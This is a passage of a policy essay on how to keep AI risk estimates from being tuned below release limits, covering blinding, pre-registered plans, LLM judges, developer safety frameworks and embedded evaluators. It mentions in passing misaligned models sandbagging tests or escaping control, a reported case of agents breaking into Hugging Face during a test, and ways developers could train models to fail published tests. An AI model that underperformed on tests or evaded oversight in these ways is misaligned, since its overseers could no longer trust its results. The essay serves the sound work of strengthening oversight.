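| Added chance of success | 100 attempts on each of three named test networks, with the model's safeguards off | The better of two listed harnesses counts. Cheating counts as success if it would work on a real network. Experts complete the table that converts scores into probabilities before the test. |
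| Loss per success | All break-ins in the same database over five years | The analysts exclude none. They deduct money recovered from backups only where the database records it. |

1. **Experts.** Each expert gives a lowest, highest and best value for every input they judge. They discuss the highest and lowest answers, then revise their own once. All six count equally, and each simulated result uses the answers of a single expert.
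2. **Decision.** The developer may release the model only if the mean of 100,000 simulated results, plus 25% for abilities the tests may have missed, is below $10 million. It will also publish the median, the 95th percentile, and the mean with the other harness and with all cheating scored as failure.
3. **Pilot runs.** The analysts tried four sets of instructions on an earlier version of the model, in 60 attempts, and kept the set that succeeded most often. They have used the same formula for two previous models, with results of $4 million and $7 million.
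4. **Planned changes.** If the model fails all of its first 20 attempts on a network, the analysts will switch to an easier network named in the plan. If it succeeds in all 20, they will switch to a harder one. They will report both sets of attempts.
5. **Corrections.** The analysts may correct a factual error at any time, but must publish the figures from before and after. A lower figure counts only after a reviewer who has seen neither has spent equal time looking for errors that would raise it.
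6. **Other amendments.** A new data source or formula applies only from the next model onwards. If new evidence suggests that the plan seriously understates the risk, the developer will postpone the release and register a new plan.

The fourth rule follows Vaccaro and works like the rules of an adaptive drug trial. In one of her examples, researchers switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. She also suggests registering a set of versions with a rule for summarising them, which the second rule does on a small scale.

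Under this plan, the analysts could not have made the four reductions in the cyber example. Two of the inputs would come from the database: whether two names belonged to one group, and how much the victims had recovered. The experts might still find reasons to lower the other two, but they would have to do so before they knew the model's score, and they would also be estimating how many attackers the records had missed.

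The pilot disclosure would give readers one reason for caution, because the analysts chose to keep a formula that had already produced two estimates under the limit.

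## Hiding results or limits from the people who estimate AI risk

The specimen plan fixes the method before the test, but the analysts who wrote it had already seen the formula produce low figures for two earlier models. The experts also know the developer would welcome another low figure. Blinding could remove some of this influence, but the developer, or a regulator supervising it, would first have to choose what to hide.

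| Hidden from the estimators | Who holds it | When they learn it | Work it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final estimate | A program run by an outside statistician | After they have fixed every input and finished checking | Judging whether the total is plausible |
| The acceptance limit | A regulator or the developer's board | After the estimate is final | Planning safeguards and deciding how precise the estimate must be |
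| The identity of the AI model | The staff who run the tests | After graders have marked every answer | Finding faults peculiar to one model, such as frequent refusals |
| The purpose of a judgement | Whoever writes the instructions | After the last judgement | Taking extra care where a mistake would be costly |
| Part of the calculation | Each team holds its own part | When every team has finished | Noticing that two inputs overlap or depend on each other |

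Klein and Roodman suggest that a wider group in a physics collaboration, not just the analysts, should approve unblinding. In a company, that approval should come from people outside the team that wants to release the model.

Whoever knows the hidden information should also stay out of the analysts' meetings, because they could reveal it unintentionally. Klein and Roodman recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers and tap out the answer with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers. Hans failed, because he had been responding to cues that people around him gave unknowingly.

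### A hidden multiplier in the cyber example

To hide the $20 million estimate from the analysts, a secret number must go into an input that they cannot look up. If it were applied only to the final estimate, the analysts could recover the original by multiplying the four inputs, which they can see. The physicists on the Irvine gravity experiment hid the secret in one of their test masses, partly to prevent what they called "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right.

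Suppose an outside data manager keeps the records of past break-ins. A program multiplies every loss by the same secret number, drawn from between 0.25 and 4 so that halving is as likely as doubling. It draws 1.7, so the average loss of $10 million appears as $17 million:

200 attackers × 0.20 × 0.05 × $17 million = $34 million

From this figure, the analysts can tell only that the true total is between $8.5 million and $136 million. They can still do most of their work. If they exclude the break-in that cost $50 million, they see the average loss fall by 21%, as it would in the real data, but they can't see whether the estimate falls below the $10 million limit. When they have finished, the program divides their estimate by 1.7.

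In the original example, the analysts reviewed their inputs because their first answer was over the limit. If the multiplier had hidden this from them, they would have had no reason to check a high answer more carefully than a low one.

The multiplier still protects less than a similar device does in physics, because a lower chance of success means a smaller loss whatever the multiplier is. This is an inference from the example's arithmetic, not an experimental finding.

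Hiding the total stops analysts from aiming at the limit, but they can still push the estimate down. Suppose they make their four cuts of 20% blind. The figure on the screen falls from $34 million to $13.9 million, while the true total, which they can't see, falls from $20 million to $8.2 million and is now under the limit. With no other information about the total, they would have put their chance of being under the limit at about 6% before the cuts and 38% after them.

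Hiding the total probably still reduces the temptation to bias the estimate. An analyst who sees $10.2 million knows that one more small reduction will bring it under the limit, while a blinded analyst would have to bias the inputs without knowing whether that is necessary or enough. MacCoun and Perlmutter say that researchers should test how well each method of blinding works, and this one would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give the same data to two groups of analysts, pay both for staying under a limit, and let only one group see the total.

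Analysts can also work out the multiplier. If they have read that the largest break-in cost $50 million and see it in the file as $85 million, they know that the multiplier is 1.7. The data manager could remove names and dates, but then the analysts could not check the records against other reports. They may also guess the total from the figures for earlier models.

Christensen, a project scientist at the research-transparency group BITSS, quotes MacCoun and Perlmutter's advice that a program should often produce several altered versions of the data. In the cyber example, three altered copies of the loss records might give totals of $6 million, $15 million and $34 million. The analysts would then have to decide what to check if the answer came out low, as well as if it came out high. The copies would not hide a loss that the analysts already knew about.

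### Limits that stay secret

Analysts who do not know the limit cannot adjust their estimate to fit it either, even if they can see the total. But nobody can hide a limit that a developer or regulator has already published. Publishing the limit is useful, partly because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has respected a secret limit or quietly raised it.

A regulator could publish the overall limit but withhold how it divides that limit among scenarios. The analysts working on ransomware would know that all cyber losses together must stay under $10 million, but not whether their own scenario's share is $2 million or $6 million. Repeated assessments would gradually reveal the shares. If a ransomware estimate of $3 million passes and one of $5 million fails, the developer knows roughly where that scenario's limit lies when it assesses its next model.

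*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a computer can compare a secret estimate with a secret limit without showing either number to anyone. The method uses a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Two parties inspect the program, check that the fingerprint matches it, and only then send in their secrets. The standard illustration is two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. An outside statistician and a regulator could use the same method to learn only whether an estimate is above the limit.

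The developer should get only one answer for each model. If it could submit invented estimates, it could use four answers to narrow a limit between zero and $16 million to a $1 million range.

Trask and colleagues built their system to keep evaluators' test questions from developers, who might train on them, and developers' model parameters from evaluators. In the pilot, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on questions that no model had processed before. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, graded the answers. This protects the test from contamination, but "double-blind" here does not mean that the analysts worked without seeing the result or a limit.

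The pilot still depended on trust in Google. Google could not rewrite all of its software in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model, supplied the computers and ran the services that checked the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. Comparing two numbers would need only a short program, so the code should be much easier to review.

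### Experts who see only one input

A regulator could also have different experts estimate each input without telling them the limit or the other inputs, so that none of them could aim for a particular total. The two teams measuring the muon's magnetism at Brookhaven could work separately because neither needed the other's frequency to measure its own. The inputs to a risk estimate are harder to separate, because an expert who estimates how many criminals will use a model needs some idea of how well their attacks will work.

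*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* instead keeps the same experts for every input, because estimating one input helps them estimate the others. It also warns that experts who judge narrow steps may each picture a different kind of attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. The regulator could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same written scenario without the figures. If one team needed another's answer, an intermediary could pass on a rough range.

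The SaferAI procedure does hide from its experts which of their estimates will count, provided they finish before the real model is tested. They estimate the risk from imaginary models at about five levels of ability, so an expert who wanted to help the developer would have to lower all five estimates. That is not difficult, so this procedure also prevents targeted bias better than it prevents bias across all the estimates.

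The regulator might detect a reviewer's general bias towards high or low estimates by planting false figures. The SaferAI reviewer objected to all three probabilities that the researchers had falsified, but three are too few to reveal such a bias. With more planted errors, the regulator could see whether a reviewer catches figures that are too high more often than figures that are too low. A reviewer who did so would bias the estimate downwards, even if every objection was correct.

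The regulator can also have experts judge methods without seeing the results. In the football study with 29 teams, Silberzahn and Uhlmann sent all the researchers a description of each team's methods, without the team's name or results. The researchers rated each approach, commented in depth on three, and could then revise their own. In the cyber example, the developer would have to submit possible upward revisions along with its four downward ones, and outside experts would rate the evidence for each before anyone calculated its effect. The experts might still disagree. The football researchers found some approaches harder to defend than others but never agreed on which was best.

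### What AI researchers have blinded so far

A brief literature search found no AI risk estimate whose analysts worked without seeing the total or the limit. Developers may have made one without publishing it. But researchers have blinded some of the measurements that go into such estimates.

The fullest example is the trial by Hong and colleagues in which novices tried to learn laboratory techniques with or without AI. Participants could not be kept from knowing whether they had AI, but the investigators, the statistician, the data analysts and all but two of the staff did not know. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups and loaded the assignments directly into a database that concealed them from everyone else. Each participant submitted samples under a secret four-letter code. The two staff members who knew the groups collected the samples and took no part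 in designing the study, assessing samples or analysing data. Staff then assessed samples from both groups in mixed batches, so they could not infer a participant's group from when a sample arrived.

Machines took many of the measurements, so a biased grader could have had little influence. The blinding mattered more for decisions such as lowering the amount of virus that counted as success. Hong and colleagues knew this would raise the success rate, but not which group would gain more. By contrast, a risk analyst who changes an input knows whether the change will raise or lower the estimate.

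The participants knew whether they had AI, which could still have affected the result. Those without it became more convinced during the trial that it would have helped them, and some may have tried less hard because of this. Blinding also could not ensure that the results were published. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the trial, had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The trial's public registration gave some protection, since outsiders knew that the trial existed.

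Developers also use AI models as graders, and it is easy to hide a judgement's purpose from them. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the purpose affects the grade. Three AI judges marked the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set had no mention of consequences. Each of the other three added a sentence with one consequence: the model under test would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

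In the largest shift, one judge marked 23.3% of borderline answers unsafe when told that high scores would lead to release, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements, so a developer that checked only the reasoning would have missed the effect.

The 9.8-point drop is the largest of 72 comparisons, so it probably overstates the usual effect. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 as lenient, but some of those showed no change, and each judge's results share a single baseline. In a few cases, the judges were slightly stricter about openly harmful answers. Even so, hiding the consequences from graders loses nothing, because they don't need to know what will happen to a model to mark its answers.

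Hiding the purpose does not help if the developer chooses the grader after seeing the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 2026) had ten AI models judge whether answers to questions were correct. Detailed instructions made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Both effects are larger than any that Gupta and colleagues found for stated consequences, although the tasks differ. The developer should therefore name the grader and its instructions in the plan, or choose them using answers from older models.

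Blinding can also hide too much from graders. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what AI judges could see on seven public benchmarks. On two kinds of task, a system's answers got worse when it revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to conform to. In a cyber test, the model's name can be hidden from the grader, but the grader needs the record of what the model did to the network.

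Staff who have worked with a model for months may recognise its style even when its name is hidden, and they know which release is due. The test staff could mix the model's answers with answers from people and older models, and use graders from outside the company. But the developer's own analysts will usually know which model they are assessing, because they have to set up the tests and investigate refusals and crashes.

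### Warnings that cannot wait

If the model breaks out of a test network and reaches a real company's computers while the analysts are still blind, nobody should wait for unblinding before telling the people who can stop the test. MacCoun proposed that medical trials have a separate safety team that knows the full results, and a risk estimate needs the same arrangement.

In the cyber example, the outside statistician could act as this monitor. A written rule might require the statistician to immediately warn the developer's board and the regulator, but not the analysts, if the model attacks a real system or the true estimate exceeds $50 million. The statistician should report early only when the news is bad. If the statistician could also announce that an estimate was safely low, managers would have a reason to ask for news every day and to end the checking when they liked the answer.

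The rule weakens the blinding a little. Analysts who see $34 million on the screen and hear of no warning can infer that the true figure is at most $50 million. Without the rule, they would know only that it might be as high as $136 million. They would learn less if the threshold were higher, but the board would then hear about a serious risk later.

Some early warnings will be false because, as with drug trials that stop early, the estimates that cross the threshold first will often be those that contain an error or an unlucky result. The developer can pause the release while the analysts finish, and reverse the pause if the final estimate is lower. If the analysts learn of the warning before they finish, a second team that doesn't know about it should do the remaining checks. If no such team is available, the published estimate should list the choices the analysts made after they learned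 of the warning.

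## Who can hold an AI developer to its plan

The specimen plan would prevent the four reductions only if somebody compared the finished estimate with the plan and could act if the two differed. In the hypothetical example, a regulator and an outside statistician do this. Real developers have published plans, usually called safety frameworks, but these leave most of the analyst's choices open, and each company can rewrite its own.

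### What the frameworks fix

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| Fixed in advance | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
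|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels for misuse and AI research, with a more tentative approach to misalignment |
| Evaluations | No | In outline | In outline |
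| Scenarios | Broad threats, with details in later reports | Broad threats | Broad threats |
| Method of estimating risk | No | No | No |

All three companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, not by the harm they expect from it. They also see a model's test results before deciding whether it has reached a threshold. In August, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had defined that level long before it tested Astra, but it based its conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments.

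Anthropic comes closest to a numerical limit in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the yearly gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Analysts still have to decide what the pace would have been without AI and how much of the increase to attribute to it. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to put into practice.

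Anthropic publishes its conclusions in a Risk Report every three to six months. Many headings in the August *Risk Report* (2026) give these conclusions in words, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" or that some kinds of catastrophic harm are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An analyst who wanted a better result could replace "somewhat likely" with "likely" without changing any input that a reader could check.

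### How the commitments have changed

Anthropic used to specify more in advance. Its first policy, in September 2023, named evaluations that would show whether a model needed stronger safeguards. The company has since dropped or loosened several commitments, and it gives a reason for each change.

| Date | Old term | New term | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Run evaluations specified in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
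| 31 March 2025 | Define the evaluations for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
| 14 May 2025 | Security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Insiders add little to the risks this level covers |
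| 24 February 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | A pause by one company could let the least careful developers set the pace |

The October 2024 change bears most directly on risk estimates. Anthropic (2026) disclosed alongside it where the company had departed from the first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks the policy specified. It had also left out of some tests basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the extra risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

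Readers could judge these departures only because the old policy was specific. Anthropic's objection to fixed tests is reasonable when the tests must last for years. It is much weaker against a plan like the specimen, which covers one model and which the developer registers shortly before testing.

The revision of 14 May 2025 came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its third level of safeguards. The company argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with biological weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for evading the safeguards than through theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it. The dates do not show whether the coming release influenced the revision.

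Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the other change made that spring. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it released Claude Opus 4 without the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the summary on its website, so readers had to compare the documents to find it.

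The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed its main limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the new policy, it must delay a model that has crossed the automated research threshold only if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, or if all of them have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the result as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair description of the limit, but the company kept firmer duties about procedure, including a public record of every revision.

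Anthropic may still pause when its policy does not require it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI also narrowed its framework in April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. According to The Decoder, a capability now qualifies for tracking only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria, but thezvi rejects that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Dropping a whole category lets a developer avoid estimating that risk, so it has no need to adjust the estimate.

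### What the law adds

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025. They must write a framework that describes and justifies how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They review the framework at least once a year. Whenever they change it, they record the date, the changes and the reasons, and send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office.

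The chapter also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to report their modelling, assumptions and safety margin. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. But they choose the method, and they may give the estimate as a probability, a score or a position on a grid. The cyber developer could multiply four inputs for one model and use a grid for the next if it justified both.

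California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. If they make an important change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely.

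Suppose the cyber scenario were large enough for SB 53 to cover it. The developer could raise its threshold on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. If it instead reduced its count of attackers, and its framework had never described how it counts them, it would not have to explain the reduction, because the duty to explain covers only changes to the framework. The law does, however, also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

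The state can act after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control. The best known took place in July, when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who would notice a departure

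Five kinds of holder could keep a dated copy of a developer's plan and compare it with what the developer did.

| Holder | What it could detect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Almost any departure, including an undocumented one | The plan, unredacted reports and protection from retaliation |
| An auditor | Missed steps, unexplained changes and errors in the calculation | Dated drafts, data and code |
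| An embedded evaluator | Choices that never reached a report, such as discarded test runs | Test logs, internal messages and freedom to talk to staff |
| A regulator | The same errors as an auditor, and differences between companies | Legal power to demand records, and staff who can redo the estimate |
| A public registry | Late, missing or altered plans | A dated copy of every version |

Anthropic gives its staff a substantial role by sharing the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and letting them report breaches of the policy anonymously. However, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

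About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers do not judge the substance of its decisions, so they could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and have no reason to ask why four inputs had all gone down. Anthropic must arrange a fuller outside review if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public report that readers cannot judge its conclusions. It must also arrange one whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, requests it, though that review may stay private or cover only part of the report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

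METR's recent work inside Anthropic shows what outsiders can find with better access. The group studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, which a reader with only the public version could not have done, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall.

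The estimate does not mean that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for doubled progress. That threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and Anthropic measures the change against the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, not against the previous year. METR itself warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. It could not publish more detailed figures because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, both a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up.

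A regulator could demand the withheld figures. It could also require a developer to get approval before changing its method, as bank supervisors do for important changes to risk models. Unless the regulator had people who could repeat the calculation, it would have to accept the developer's account of why the change was an improvement.

Running a registry takes far less expertise. Like a trial registry, it would keep every version of a plan with its date. For plans with details that could help an attacker, the developer could keep the text private and lodge only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. An auditor could later recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the text. The registry would have to record how many plans a developer lodged for each model. Otherwise, the developer could register ten and later reveal only the one that gave the lowest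 estimate.

Anthropic keeps a similar archive for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a February goal to find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty. The entry includes the deadline, the planned comparison and the date of completion. Anthropic controls the archive, so outsiders who haven't kept copies have to trust the company not to alter entries.

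### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By the end of November both companies had begun to act on these commitments, but neither had shown that evaluators would have that much access.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

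The right to publish has been harder to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

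OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests of model behaviour after training. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

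These terms give assessors far less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had asked for a broader study and that OpenAI acknowledged the difference in a footnote.

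Apollo did secure a useful right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). For example, an employee might tell Apollo that analysts had tested a model with three harnesses and reported only the lowest score. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

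As thezvi observes, none of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Even if one were, the assessors could not use the *Preparedness Framework* to detect a tuned risk estimate, because it does not specify how to calculate risk.

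## Whether commitment in advance would stop the tuning

Suppose the law required the developer to file a plan with a regulator before testing its model, and the plan had to be as specific as the specimen. This would keep the cyber estimate from drifting below $10 million only if four premises hold.

1. Analysts make the choices that bias an estimate once they can foresee its result, so they cannot bias it if they choose earlier.
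2. The developer can list those choices beforehand.
3. Somebody will notice a departure from the plan, and it will cost the developer something.
4. An outdated method does less harm than tuning.

Each premise has a weakness, and a remedy for one often makes another worse.

### Tuning at the planning stage

The formula in the specimen plan gave $4 million and $7 million for the developer's two previous models. If the estimate grows by the same proportion again, the next one will be $12.25 million, which the analysts can work out while they are still writing the plan. Suppose they then decide to compare the median with the limit instead of the mean. The median was about 70% of the mean in the earlier example, so they can expect a figure of about $8.6 million. They could register this method, follow it exactly and pass any audit.

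Pre-registration works better in medicine because the company does not know which choice will help it. In the blood pressure trial, a useless pill might by chance look good at week 12 and bad at week 24. A company that has to name one of those weeks in advance gains nothing by choosing carefully. A risk analyst, however, usually knows which way a choice will move the estimate. In the cyber example, the median will be below the mean whatever the model scores. Committing to a plan therefore stops analysts from exploiting chance, but they can still plan to use a method that lowers every estimate.

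Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of current models cannot reliably predict what later models will be able to do. A dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the simpler ability that developers treat as its warning sign.

This uncertainty makes tuning in advance harder. Suppose the next estimate has a 90% chance of falling between half and double the forecast of $12.25 million. An analyst who waits and sees $12.25 million needs to lower it by just over 18% to get under the limit. An analyst who must choose the method beforehand, and wants to be 95% sure of getting under the limit, needs a method that lowers the result by 59%, which a reviewer is much more likely to notice.

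The regulator could have outsiders write the plan. They would have no reason to prefer the median, but they would know less about the model and would depend on the developer to tell them which tests are too easy. The regulator should appoint the outsiders itself, because a developer that could choose them would soon learn which groups write lenient plans. The regulator should also look for the opposite bias, since people who worry about AI may prefer methods that give high figures.

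The developer could also commit to a plan before training the model, when its forecasts are least certain. Early commitment also helps when a model might be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model could escape control during training or internal use, before anyone has estimated the risk of releasing it. But the plan would be months older by the time of the test, and the developer could train the model to suit it. As a compromise, the developer could register the formula, the data sources and the rule for comparing the result with the limit before training, and let outsiders choose the test networks and software shortly before the test.

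### When a test costs a dollar to repeat

A developer can also try many versions of a test in private and register only the one with the lowest result. Vaccaro accepts that registration has this weakness and includes disclosure of pilot runs in her template to counter it. A dishonest researcher could still lie, though at greater risk of discovery.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) doubted whether cheap experiments need registration. Their paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, uses AI models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. All the experiments in its first version cost only about $50 (Horton, 2023). In a passage quoted by Vaccaro, they argue that registration suits experiments whose high cost already discourages researchers from trying many versions. They found it hard to see the benefit when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

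In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues accept that researchers could try many sets of instructions and report only the answers they like. They propose that researchers test many variations and publish their code. In one of their experiments, AI models with different political views judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The main effects remained when they repeated the experiment in ten languages, with ten rewritten stories, and with ten stories that an AI model had written specifically to produce different answers.

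Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are easy to rerun, because the effort required used to limit how many versions researchers tried. She compares such experiments with reviews that combine published studies. These are also easy to redo, and registering them is now widely accepted. Published code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment, but it does not show what the researchers tried first, and reviewers seldom have time to test the alternatives.

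Horton and colleagues have the better argument when anyone can run the variations. A critic who doubts the shovel result can try 50 new stories in an afternoon and learn more from them than from a dated plan. But outsiders cannot do this with most AI risk estimates, because they do not have the unreleased model with its safeguards off. They also cannot easily repeat an expert panel or an eight-week laboratory trial. Registration is most useful when the developer can easily repeat a test and nobody else can. A regulator with access to the model could run the variations itself and would depend less on the developer's account of its pilot runs.

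### Published tests as training targets

If the developer publishes its plan, critics can find mistakes in it, but the people who train the model can read it too. The specimen lists three test networks. Staff who wanted a low estimate could train the model to refuse or fail on any network with the same features. The model could still attack other networks, so its test success rate would no longer show what criminals could do with it. Developers more often have a reason to train a model to do well on a public test, which also makes the score reflect the training more than the model's ability.

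This can also happen by accident, because AI models learn from enormous collections of text that may include a published test. Horton and colleagues rewrote the shovel story partly because the model might have memorised the original study. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

Machine learning researchers usually deal with this problem by holding back some test questions. A regulator could write reserve scenarios and keep them secret until the test. It would lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each in advance, to prove that it had not written them after seeing the results. Suppose the model succeeds in 4% of attempts on the published networks and 15% on equally difficult reserve networks. The gap would suggest that the model had learned to fail the published test, and the regulator could use the higher rate.

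Keeping reserve scenarios secret has two drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a scenario for mistakes until the regulator has used it. Once it has been used, the developer knows it too, so a regulator that has 12 scenarios and uses three for each model will run out after four models.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping some scenarios private for a different reason. A misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that people have not imagined or prepared to detect. The paper acknowledges that secrecy would make it harder to share and combine information about risks. For example, a hospital cannot prepare for a kind of attack that only the regulator knows about.

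### Dangers that no plan lists

A developer can list the choices involved in estimating a danger it knows about. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those someone has imagined and those nobody has imagined. A plan can include only the first two kinds, and whoever writes it may overlook some of those.

Their model gives the size of the resulting error. Let λ be the number of times a year a danger is expected to occur, ξ the average loss each time, and π the chance that analysts who do not search systematically for new scenarios will think of it. On average, their estimate will be too low by

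(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the new model can corrupt a victim's backups without anyone noticing, causing a loss of $100 million once every 20 years. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If the analysts have a 40% chance of thinking of this danger, their estimate will be $3 million too low on average, but any single estimate will either include the whole $5 million or omit it. If the true figure is $13 million, an estimate that omits the danger will come to $8 million and pass without anyone having tuned it.

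Some omissions are especially likely with AI because models learn from different material than people do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which could identify biological threats that human experts have missed.

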